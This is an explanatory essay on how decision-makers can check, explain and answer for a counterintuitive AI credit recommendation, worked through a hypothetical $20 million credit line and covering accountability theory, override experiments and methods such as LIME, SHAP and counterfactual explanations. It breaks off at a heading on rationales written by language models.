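# Justifying Unexpected AI Recommendations: Explanation and Accountability in High-Stakes Business Decisions

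## What makes a recommendation counterintuitive, and what accountability asks of the person who follows it

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise on decisions that people once made using their own judgment, such as whom to lend to, which payments look fraudulent and how much risk to carry. The advice is often close to what an experienced person would have said, but sometimes it is counterintuitive, meaning that it contradicts what competent people in the field expect. Such advice puts the decision-maker in a difficult position, because they will have to answer for the result whether they follow the system or overrule it. Their position is harder still if the system is opaque, which means that its users cannot tell how it gets from input to output because the process is secret, too complex or both.

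In a hypothetical case, a bank has granted a food distributor a $20 million credit line, and the distributor has drawn all of it. The bank's model estimates a 14% risk that the distributor will default within a year. The bank's credit officers estimate 2%, because the company has paid on time for 12 years. The model recommends cutting the line to $8 million, which would require the distributor to repay $12 million. The chief credit officer must decide whether to follow the recommendation, and then defend the decision to the board's risk committee and to the customer.

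If a default wiped out the whole loan, the expected loss on the full line would be $2.8 million by the model's estimate and $0.4 million by the officers'. The chief credit officer cannot rely on the next year's outcome to show which choice was right. A company with a true default risk of 14% still has an 86% chance of getting through the year, so survival would be only weak evidence for the officers' estimate. A default would be stronger evidence for the model's, because it is seven times as likely under that estimate, but companies with a 2% risk do sometimes default.

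### Rules nobody can follow and rules nobody can make sense of

Complaints about "black boxes" tend to conflate several problems, which *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates. A company may keep its model secret, or may disclose it in a form that only programmers can read, but both problems can arise without machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of taking them from a programmer. Selbst and Barocas argued that machine learning is distinctive because its rules can be inscrutable and can be nonintuitive, two problems that people who call for explanations often treat as one.

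A model is inscrutable when it has so many complicated, interdependent rules that nobody can understand them, even with full access. The minimum test of whether a model can be understood is whether a person could work out its output from given inputs in their head. This is easier if the model is linear (each additional year of on-time payments lowers the estimated risk by the same amount), monotonic (another year of on-time payments never raises it) and continuous (a small change in the inputs never makes the estimate jump). Having fewer variables also helps, because people can't picture a relationship in more than three dimensions.

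A nonintuitive rule poses a different problem, because people can read and even apply it without being able to say why it should hold. Selbst and Barocas quote an example from Winnie Taylor, who described a working credit-scoring system in a 1980 law review article. The system gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 for anything from there to roughly three and a half years. Applicants didn't get 39 points again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas fairly cite the system for its complexity, but this one rule is easy to read, even though it is hard to think of a reason for it.

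They chose the word "nonintuitive" deliberately, and distinguish it in a footnote from two similar words. An "unintuitive" result is one that nobody would have expected but everybody understands once they hear the explanation. A "counterintuitive" result is the opposite of what one expected. They reserved "nonintuitive" for phenomena that people cannot reason about intuitively at all. The bank's 14% is counterintuitive on the day it arrives, but how to classify it afterwards depends on the reason for it. If the figure rests on news that the distributor's biggest customer is closing half its shops, the officers would understand it, and the surprise would have been merely unintuitive. If it rests on the hour of the day at which the distributor files its accounts, they would know the rule but have no idea what to do with it. If it results from thousands of small interactions among variables,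 they may never be able to identify a rule.

A usable description of a model's rules addresses inscrutability, but addressing nonintuitiveness requires an explanation of why the rules are what they are. A better description does not provide that explanation. Simplifying the model does not provide it either, because a short, plain model can still rely on a strange variable.

### A clear rule can still be a bad one

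In a well-known example from medicine, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model predicting complications from pneumonia associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma watched their breathing, went to hospital earlier, and got faster and more focused treatment because the staff thought they were at higher risk. Anyone who used the model to decide which patients could safely wait could therefore have delayed the treatment that helped lower these patients' risk.

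The doctors' knowledge of asthma exposed the mistake. The description of the rule only let them apply that knowledge. Selbst and Barocas illustrate this by supposing that the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead. Doctors have no ready explanation for such a link, so they would have no good reason to trust the finding, but it would also be wrong to dismiss it as an accident of the data. In their account, people rely on intuition, usually without acknowledging it, to get from knowing what a rule is to judging that it is sound, and this works only when they already know the subject.

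Intuition can also mislead people. Another famous model, which distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, relied on snow in the background. The reason seems obvious, since wolves live where it snows. But Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing up the example, they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow and had to look it up. An explanation linking snow to huskies would have been just as convincing.

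Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe the gap more formally, using *f* for the real phenomenon, *h\** for the model and *g\** for the explanation of the model. The model is reliable if *h\** predicts the outcomes that *f* produces, and the explanation is faithful if *g\** correctly describes what *h\** does. Neither check examines how *f* works, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not show that the world operates by the model's rule. Showing that requires other evidence, such as independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

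They are writing about science, and they concede that reliable tracking is enough for prediction alone. For a lender, this means that a good record of predictions on similar borrowers is enough if the bank claims only that borrowers with this profile default about 14% of the time. But if the bank tells the distributor that slow-moving stock is pushing the company towards default, it is making a claim about how the business works, so it needs evidence about the business.

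### Answering for the decision

Accountability here means a relation between an actor and a forum, following a definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) that much later work has borrowed. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, had European Union institutions in mind, but researchers now apply the definition to algorithmic systems. *Accountability Capture* (2025), for example, does so in a study of the records that organisations keep about these systems.

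An arrangement that lacks any of these elements is weaker than accountability. A bank that published its model's code would be transparent, but it would not be accountable until a particular body could question it about the code and judge the answers. A risk committee that caps lending to food companies in January exercises control, but nobody has had to explain anything. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as the difference between being held to account and handing over information with no commitment attached. The consequences need not be formal or take the form of penalties.

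In the invented case, the chief credit officer is the decision owner, the named person who has authority to accept or reject the recommendation and who answers for the choice. The risk committee is a full forum because it can question the officer, reverse the decision and damage the officer's career. The customer, a distributor, is a weaker forum. It can demand reasons and take its business elsewhere, but what the bank owes it depends on the contract and the law. Bovens doubted whether clients and interest groups always qualify as forums, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction. The officer also faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, because the two forums want different things. The committee will ask how much money was at risk and how carefully the bank checked the figure, while the distributor will ask why 12 years of punctual payment count for so little.

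The opposite problem is that of many hands. One team built the model, another supplied the data, the credit officers produced the 2%, and an outsider would struggle to work out who contributed what. Organisations commonly have the person at the top answer to outsiders and then hold subordinates to account internally. This is quick, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a penalty should match a person's contribution.

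Being accountable for an outcome is different from having caused it, being to blame for it or being legally liable for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) combine Bovens's scheme with moral philosophy. They take their notion of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg: a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and their action was faulty. If the bank takes back its $12 million and the distributor collapses for lack of cash, the decision helped cause the default that the model had predicted. Whether the chief credit officer is to blame depends on whether the decision was faulty given what the bank knew. Legal liability can arise without any fault. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) give the example of strict product liability in the United States, under which a manufacturer pays for the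 injury that a badly designed product causes, whatever its reasons for the design.

Accountability requires none of the three. The committee may ask for an account even in a year when the distributor prospers and nobody is harmed. It may also ask someone who did little to cause the outcome, since organisations, as Cooper and colleagues note, designate people as accountable because of their rank or their ability to explain. The software cannot take that person's place. Cooper and colleagues count blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability because it hides the people who ought to answer.

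### Explaining the output and justifying the choice

Bovens's actor has to both explain and justify. An explanation is an account of why the system produced its output, while a justification is an account of why it was reasonable to act on that output. People often blur the two in ordinary speech, as does some of the literature. Doshi-Velez and colleagues at one point describe an explanation as the "reasons or justifications" for an outcome. They then define it more narrowly as a description, understandable to people, of how a decision-maker got from a set of inputs to a conclusion. They add that a useful explanation lets an observer tell how far a given input influenced the output. Some kinds of explanation do this better than others.

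People affected by a decision generally want to know what justifies it, not only what caused it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives the example of an applicant who asks why a bank refused them a credit card and wants reasons that would justify the refusal. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) makes a similar argument about courts. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not a report of the judge's brain activity. A judge may rely on an expert witness, but cannot justify a judgment merely by noting that an expert has settled the matter, and Górski holds banks that use credit scores to the same standard. He also cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on opaque risk scores because "computer said so", and families suffered discrimination. Górski writes about consumer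 credit, so his legal argument does not fully apply to a company with a $20 million line, but his point that deferring to an expert is not a justification still applies.

Accounts differ somewhat on how the two jobs fit together. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification, so the decision-maker must also say why the decision was right and just. Górski is more willing to leave the model's inner workings unexplained and ask instead why the bank considers these data relevant and how it uses the score in its procedure. If a chief credit officer cannot say what drove the 14%, the defence is incomplete on the first view, but on the second, a good account of the procedure, perhaps including how the bank built and tested the model, might be enough to complete it.

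*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes epistemic justification, which concerns whether the output is reliable, from moral justification, which includes fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected. Moral justification nearly always requires epistemic justification, because an unreliable model will rarely treat people fairly, but a reliable output can still be morally unjustified. The 14% could be exactly right and the immediate loss of $12 million could still be indefensible treatment of a customer of 12 years' standing, particularly if a slower reduction would protect the bank nearly as well. The model has in effect produced both an estimate and a proposed action, and explaining the estimate does not justify the action.

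### What surprise does to the task

People ask for explanations when something looks abnormal. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports from research in psychology that they want to know why this happened instead of what they expected. The credit officers want to know why the model returned 14% and not 2%. This is sensible up to a point, because explanations take time, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues count a reason to suspect an error among the ordinary conditions for demanding one. But it means that errors in expected results can go unquestioned. If the model had returned 2%, nobody would have called a meeting, even though 2% might have been just as wrong.

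Studies suggest that professionals are more easily persuaded by AI advice that agrees with their own judgment. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) showed mental health professionals and psychology students a mock AI system's advice on patient assessment. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more readily when it matched their own diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when it did not. *‘Just like I thought’* found the same tendency among police officers, and explaining the recommendations did not affect the officers' trust in them. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI advice that matched a person's first judgment made them more certain of it.

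Other evidence points towards too much deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, people's tendency to rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants on an annotation task were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. The two sets of findings may be compatible. An annotator probably has no firm opinion before the suggestion appears, whereas a credit officer with 12 years of payment records does. If that explains the difference, the bank's officers are more likely to dismiss the 14% too quickly than to accept it too readily.

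Both reactions occur in hospitals. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI results there often differed from the doctors' first reading and came without reasons. These differences made doctors in all three departments less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly worked through the differences and built the AI results into their own judgment, which took time they hardly had. Those reading scans for breast cancer and bone age either ignored the tool or accepted its output without much reflection.

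Neither habit would serve the bank. As Selbst and Barocas point out, much of the value of machine learning lies in patterns that people would not have found by intuition, so a lender that follows its model only when the officers already agree has paid for a system that never changes a decision. A lender that always follows its model will sooner or later act on its own version of the asthma rule. Useful discoveries and the worst mistakes can look alike at first, and officers can't rely on the professional intuition that helps them sort good outputs from bad ones in ordinary cases, because a counterintuitive recommendation contradicts it. For the 14%, the chief credit officer therefore needs evidence from a source other than the officers' expectations or the model's own output.

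## Checking whether a surprising recommendation is an error or a discovery

The chief credit officer can gather some of this evidence in a day. It makes sense to start with checks that take an hour and could end the inquiry, such as looking for a mistyped figure, and to leave until last those that take months or put money at risk. Passing every check would rule out the most common errors in the distributor's 14% risk figure, but it would not prove the figure correct.

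### What the model predicted, and from what data

The officer should first confirm what the number means. "Default" could refer to a payment 90 days late or to insolvency, and a bank usually loses much less on a late payer than on an insolvent one. A busy reader could also easily confuse a score that puts the distributor among the riskiest 14% of borrowers with a 14% chance of default. The officer should check the recommended limit of $8 million separately, because it comes from a rule that someone at the bank chose for converting risk into a limit.

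A prediction can be correct but not be the one a decision requires. Caruana's talk slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), described the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know what would happen without that care. Similarly, the bank's model estimates how often borrowers defaulted given the way the bank treated them, so it doesn't show whether cutting this line would save money.

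The next step is to trace each input back to its source. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia model whose graph for heart rate had an odd shape. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently treated everything in that range as normal and entered a zero. If a hospital later entered a healthy patient's true rate of 70, that value would have been absent from the model's training data. A bank could make the same mistake if one analyst enters a missing stock figure as zero and another leaves it blank.

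Contradictions within the output can also help reveal errors. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people and algorithms evaluated loan applications together. The collaboration added much more value when the evaluators used inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations to identify and override flawed ones. An analyst at the distributor could change one input at a time and look for results that make no sense, such as a risk estimate that rises when debt falls.

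A data check mainly finds wrong numbers. If the inputs are correct but the model applies a bad rule to them, the output will still be wrong, and a clean check may make people trust it more than they should.

### Cases unlike those the model learned from

A model can return a precise-looking estimate for a case that resembles almost nothing in its training data. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death appeared to drop after age 100. Caruana and colleagues doubted the drop was real because the data contained very few patients aged 95 or older. They had trained the model 100 times on resampled versions of the data, and the results for the oldest patients varied so much that they were consistent with no drop. The model also showed an odd jump in risk at about age 86, and they suggested training on a different sample to see whether it persisted.

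The bank can similarly count how many borrowers in the training data were food distributors of about this size with fully drawn lines, and retrain the model on different samples to see how much the 14% estimate changes. If it ranges from 4% to 25%, the model's estimate conflicts less with the officers' judgment than it seems to.

Having many similar cases may not help if conditions have changed since the firm collected them. In 2018, Zillow Group, which runs a large American property website, started Zillow Offers to buy homes directly from sellers and resell them. The price it could safely pay for a home depended on a forecast of what that home would sell for months later. House prices then soared. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It also wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because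 it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to recover. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company had bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032. The write-down averaged about $31,000 for each home bought.

Chief executive Rich Barton said on the call with investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). Zillow Group also lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes fast enough, which pushed some sales into the next quarter and made the company rely on forecasts further ahead. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* also lists the amount of capital required as a reason. The company's announcement does not show that staff found particular offers surprising and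 made them anyway. If any did, searching the data for similar houses would probably have reassured them, because the market had changed, not the houses.

An unfamiliar case or a changed market weakens the reason for believing the model's estimate, but doesn't make the estimate wrong. It may weaken the reason for believing the officers' 2% just as much, because 12 years of punctual payments are also data from the past.

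### Patterns that past decisions created

The asthma rule came from a large American project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home instead of in a hospital. The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine inputs through so many learned weights that people can't read them as rules. On one dataset, a neural network had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as riskier than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

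The project also tested a less accurate system that produced readable rules, which is how researchers found the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and this was the prompt treatment behind the rule.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the neural networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women had also received intensive treatment and appeared to be at low risk for the same reason. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

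Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It reproduced the asthma pattern and linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before removing either pattern. Their caution was reasonable, because people can easily invent a story about past practice to explain almost any result they dislike.

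In the invented case, the artefact could instead make a sound company look risky. Suppose the bank has often cut credit lines once they were fully drawn, and some of those customers then ran out of cash and defaulted. The model would learn that a fully drawn line predicts default, even though the bank's cuts caused some of the defaults. The officer could test this by looking at customers who had fully drawn their lines but whose lines the bank didn't cut. If they defaulted as often as the customers whose lines were cut, the cuts probably don't explain the pattern. If they defaulted less often, the result is harder to interpret, because the bank may have spared them because they were safer. A randomised trial would separate the two explanations, but few banks would cut credit lines at random.

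### What people know that the model does not

The officers should now list facts relevant to the distributor's risk that the model didn't have. Their 12 years of experience may not belong on this list. If payment history is already one of the inputs, the estimate reflects it, and lowering the estimate because of it would count the same evidence twice. A guarantee that the distributor's owner signed last week does belong, as does news of a lost customer, which would raise the estimate.

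People are poor at telling an algorithm's errors from its discoveries. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products after showing them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving it about the same weight whether or not they had useful information that it lacked. They therefore relied on it too much when they had such information and too little when they didn't, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%.

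At the bank, splitting the difference between 14% and 2% would give 8% whether the officers had just seen a signed guarantee or had only a feeling about the company. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should move its forecast to allow for information it did not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. This may be better because an officer with nothing to add would have to answer "not at all".

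In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people who gave too little weight to AI predictions did so more because they overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI.

Field experiments in retail show that overrides can make or lose money. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets most prices, and managers can override it only to lower a price. The managers follow fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, but they propose the same discount for a product in every country. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested the overrides by randomly blocking some of them. The first experiment, which the managers did not know about, covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the half of the overrides with the worst company profit forecasts.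 Blocking them raised prices by about 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but profit more than tripled.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among the products that managers had repriced, blocking cut revenue by 38% but had no significant effect on profit overall. However, blocking the better-rated half of the overrides reduced profit. Both experiments lasted about two weeks, which is short for a business where managers sometimes discount goods to avoid excess stock.

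Two experiments on stocking decisions, rather than prices, at car-parts retailers also produced mixed results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that overrides by merchants, the staff who manage the product range, reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants adjust the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm then used to make the stocking decision. Profitability rose by 4.92%, with larger gains for products with less sales history, as one would expect if human knowledge helps most where the algorithm has little data.

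These results don't carry over directly to a $20 million loan, but they are evidence against settling the disagreement by seniority. The officers' case for an override is strongest if the distributor is unlike most borrowers in the data and they can name a fact that the model lacks.

### What earlier disagreements show

A record of earlier disagreements gives the bank a starting estimate that does not depend on how confident anyone is. In the invented case, the bank has investigated 200 disagreements of this size and traced 60 of them, or 30%, to faults in the model. A fault is something like a wrong input or a bad rule, and a borrower's survival alone does not count as one.

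The bank also knows how well its data check works. It catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs. Applied to the 200 disagreements, it would catch 48 of the 60 faults and miss 12. It would flag 14 of the 140 sound outputs and pass 126. A clean result would therefore come up 138 times, and 12 of those outputs would be faulty. As a formula:

P(fault after a clean check) = (0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 9%

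This example assumes that the model's 14% estimate of default risk is right if the model is sound and the officers' 2% is right if it is faulty. After a clean check, the blended risk is 0.91 × 14% + 0.09 × 2%, or about 13%. If the check raises a flag, the chance of a fault rises to 48 in 62, or 77%, and the blended risk falls to just under 5%. Both results are weighted averages of the two estimates, like the answers of the participants who averaged by habit, but here the weights depend on the evidence.

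The record has weaknesses. If the bank followed the model and cut a customer's credit line, and the customer then repaid and left, nobody can know whether that customer would have defaulted on the full line. Overrides also affect later versions of the model. In retail, according to CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), when managers override a price, they change the sales data that the algorithm uses to update its recommendations.

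The 80% is also an average over different kinds of fault. The check probably catches nearly all mistyped figures but very few distortions caused by past practice. If the officers are mainly worried that the bank's own cuts led the model to treat fully drawn lines as a sign of risk, a clean data check should reassure them much less than the 9% suggests.

### When cutting the line pays

The bank earns money on the loan, so a high risk of default does not by itself justify the cut. The earlier expected loss of $2.8 million assumed that a default would wipe out the whole loan. Suppose instead that the bank would lose 40% of it, a share that lenders call the loss given default. Cutting the line by $12 million would then avoid an expected loss of $12 million × 40% × 13%, or about $0.62 million a year. The bank would give up $0.36 million a year in margin, leaving an expected net gain of about $0.26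 million a year.

The break-even default risk, at which the two amounts are equal, is $0.36 million divided by $4.8 million (40% of $12 million), or 7.5%. This is well above the officers' 2% and well below the model's 14%. The data check matters because the blended risk is above break-even if the check is clean and below it if the check raises a flag.

The distributor may also take its other business elsewhere if the bank cuts its line. If that business is worth $0.2 million a year, the cost of cutting rises to $0.56 million and the break-even risk to 11.7%. The blended 13% is still above break-even, but the bank's expected gain shrinks to about $0.06 million.

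The table shows how far each assumption would have to move, with the others held fixed, before cutting stopped paying.

| Assumption | Value used | Cutting stops paying if only the margin is lost | Cutting stops paying if $0.2m of other business goes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default risk when the model is sound | 14% | below 8.0% | below 12.6% |
| Loss given default | 40% | below 23% | below 36% |
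| Share of past disagreements that were model faults | 30% | above 84% | above 52% |
| Share of faults that the data check catches | 80% | at no value | below 49% |
| Rise in default risk that the cut itself causes | none | above 8.2 points | above 1.9 points |

If the bank would keep the other business, cutting would still pay even if the bank were badly wrong about how often its model fails, or ran a data check that caught nothing. If the bank would lose that business, the answer depends on small differences that nobody there is likely to know. The 14% would have to be right to within about one and a half percentage points, and the loss given default to within four. So the officer may learn more from talking to the person who manages the distributor's account than from another week of testing the model.

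The last row of the table is especially important because the distributor would still owe $8 million after the cut, and taking $12 million out of its business could make it more likely to default on the rest. If the other business is also at stake, a rise of two percentage points in that risk would wipe out the gain. The model's estimate can't show how much the cut would raise the risk, for the same reason that the pneumonia model couldn't show what would happen to asthma patients at home.

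These calculations treat a dollar of expected loss as equal to a dollar of margin. A bank that could not comfortably absorb an $8 million loss on one customer might reasonably cut the credit line at a risk below 7.5%.

### Trying a small or reversible step first

Zalando's first experiment was a pilot for its second. The company began by blocking the overrides it expected to perform worst, because this seemed least likely to cost money. Its algorithm also works under standing limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change, which reduce the damage from an unreliable forecast.

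Zillow Group could not back out as easily. When it announced the closure, it still had homes under contract, and it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought.

The bank could leave the line unchanged for three months while it asks for current accounts and a stock report. If the default risk is spread evenly over the year, the expected cost of waiting is about $65,000, or about $15,000 if the cut would also drive away the other business. That is cheap if the new figures could change the decision. If the distributor survives those three months, that would be even weaker evidence than surviving a year, because a company with a 14% annual risk of default has about a 96% chance of getting through a quarter and one with a 2% risk has about a 99.5% chance.

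The bank could instead cut the line by only $3 million, but the merits of a partial cut depend on how the distributor reacts. It would bring a quarter of the savings and cost a quarter of the margin, so the break-even risk would stay at 7.5% if the distributor kept its other business at the bank. If the distributor took offence and moved that business, the break-even risk would be 24%, and the partial cut would be a worse choice than the full one. The bank could offer to restore the $3 million later, but by then the distributor might have found another lender.

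## How explanations are produced, after the fact or from the model itself

The checks so far help the chief credit officer judge whether the 14% is wrong, but they don't show what produced it, and the risk committee will ask. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that distinguishes several versions of that question: how a system works, why it gave this output, why it did not give another, what it would do if the facts changed, and how to get a different result.

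The officer may receive an answer as readable rules, a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation or a written rationale. The bank can give readable rules only if it uses an interpretable model, which is simple enough for its own rules to serve as the explanation. The other three are post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate method or text after the model has produced its output. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), an interpretable model's rules represent its logic exactly, whereas post-hoc methods approximate a model and may misdescribe how it reached a decision.

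### Reading the model's own rules

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, call a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each input contributes to the prediction. Their standard example is a linear model:

prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is an input, each β is a fixed weight, and β₀ is the starting value. A decision tree with two or three "if-then" steps is just as easy to follow. Interpretability is a matter of degree, though, and depends on the reader. In logistic regression, for instance, the weighted total is the logarithm of the odds of default, so a reader needs to know some statistics to turn a weight into a change in risk.

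Generalised additive models replace each fixed weight with a curve. The curve for payment history might fall steeply over the first two years and then flatten out. Microsoft Research developed a modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes an EBM as adding up a separate contribution from each input. Analysts can chart how an input affects scores across all borrowers and list the exact contributions to one borrower's score. The readable pneumonia model was also a generalised additive model. Such models can include terms for chosen pairs of inputs, which will be important for the distributor.

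XGBoost, a common method in credit scoring, is much harder to read because it adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Its software reports importance scores, such as how often the trees use an input. But as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) points out, these scores don't show whether a higher input value makes a client look safer or riskier.

With readable rules, the officer can see how the model treats any borrower, including one with different figures. But the rules don't explain why they hold, as the asthma example showed.

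### Dividing one estimate among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of a single output. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues developed a popular method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model around one case. For the distributor, the software would create many altered versions of the company's record and run the bank's model on each. It would then fit a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the real record, and report the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

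In the notation that Babic and Cohen take from Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here f is the bank's model, x is the distributor's record, z is an altered version of x, and z′ is a simplified, yes-or-no form of z. The term πₓ(z) measures how close z is to x, so L is the squared gap between the two models, weighted towards cases similar to x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs the explanation uses. No mathematical rule determines how to measure closeness or how heavily to penalise complexity, so two analysts with different settings could give the officer different explanations of the same 14%.

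SHAP, another popular method, relies on Shapley values, which come from a part of game theory that deals with dividing a joint payoff among players. The inputs take the place of the players. An input's share is the change it makes to the estimate when the model learns it, averaged over every order in which the model could learn the inputs:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

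The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i. There are n inputs, and v(S) is the model's average estimate given only those in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the invented case, suppose the distributor differs from the bank's average borrower in only two ways. It depends on one buyer for most of its sales, and it draws heavily on its credit line at the end of each month. The portfolio's average risk is 3%. The risk rises to 5% with only the first difference, 6% with only the second, and 14% with both.

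| Order in which the model learns the facts | Added by dependence on one buyer | Added by heavy month-end drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, then drawing | 5 − 3 = 2 points | 14 − 5 = 9 points |
| Drawing, then buyer | 14 − 6 = 8 points | 6 − 3 = 3 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 5 points | 6 points |

The shares of 5 and 6 points add up to the 11 points between 3% and 14%, as Shapley values always do, but they do not show why the result was surprising. Separately, the facts add 2 and 3 points, which would bring the estimate to only 8%. Credit officers who considered each fact separately would have had little cause for alarm. The other 6 points arise only when both facts are present, and the Shapley method splits them equally. The officer therefore sees two moderately bad facts, although the model treated two fairly harmless ones as dangerous in combination.

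A model with no such interaction could produce the same attribution. If dependence on one buyer gave 8% by itself and heavy drawing gave 9% by itself, each fact would add the same amount in either order, and the shares would be 5 and 6 points. To tell the two models apart, the officer can ask for the four estimates behind the calculation, or for interaction values, which analysts can compute separately. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations, too many for anyone to read, so software uses shortcuts to calculate the attribution.

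The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If the two effects added up on the log-odds scale used in logistic regression, the combined risk would be about 9.8% instead of 8%, so the interaction would account for about 4 points instead of 6. Many tools report attributions on the log-odds scale, so the officer should ask which scale the analysts used.

An attribution also explains why the 14% differs from the portfolio average, while the credit officers want to know why it differs from their own 2%. Comparing the distributor only with other food distributors would probably change the shares, even with the same model and the same 14%.

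### Finding a change that would reverse the recommendation

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. Carlos Fernández-Loría of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and colleagues define an explanation as a set of inputs that drives a decision, so that changing the whole set changes the decision but changing only part of it does not, according to the university's summary.

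Suppose the bank leaves a credit line unchanged when the model's estimate is below 7.5%, the break-even risk. If the distributor's month-end drawing were normal, the estimate would be 5% and the model would not recommend a cut. Less dependence on one buyer would also be enough, because it would lower the estimate to 6%. Each change is therefore a correct counterfactual on its own, and an explanation that required both would not meet the definition. An analyst who reports only one is choosing between them. The one about drawing is probably more useful to the distributor, which could change its borrowing pattern much faster than it could find new buyers.

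An officer who had seen only the attribution might have subtracted drawing's 6 points from 14% and expected 8%, which would still trigger the cut. That answer would be right for the model without an interaction, where neither change alone would prevent the cut. Fernández-Loría and colleagues argue more generally that importance weights can't show whether and how an input affects a decision, and that an input with a large effect on a prediction may have little effect on the decision.

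Analysts find a counterfactual by running the bank's model on altered inputs, so the 5% is exactly what that model would return, not a forecast of what would happen to the company. If the distributor smoothed its drawing by paying its suppliers late, the estimate would fall even though the real risk might rise. Analysts also learn little from the counterfactual about the rest of the model, including what it would estimate for the next borrower.

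### Reasons that a language model writes

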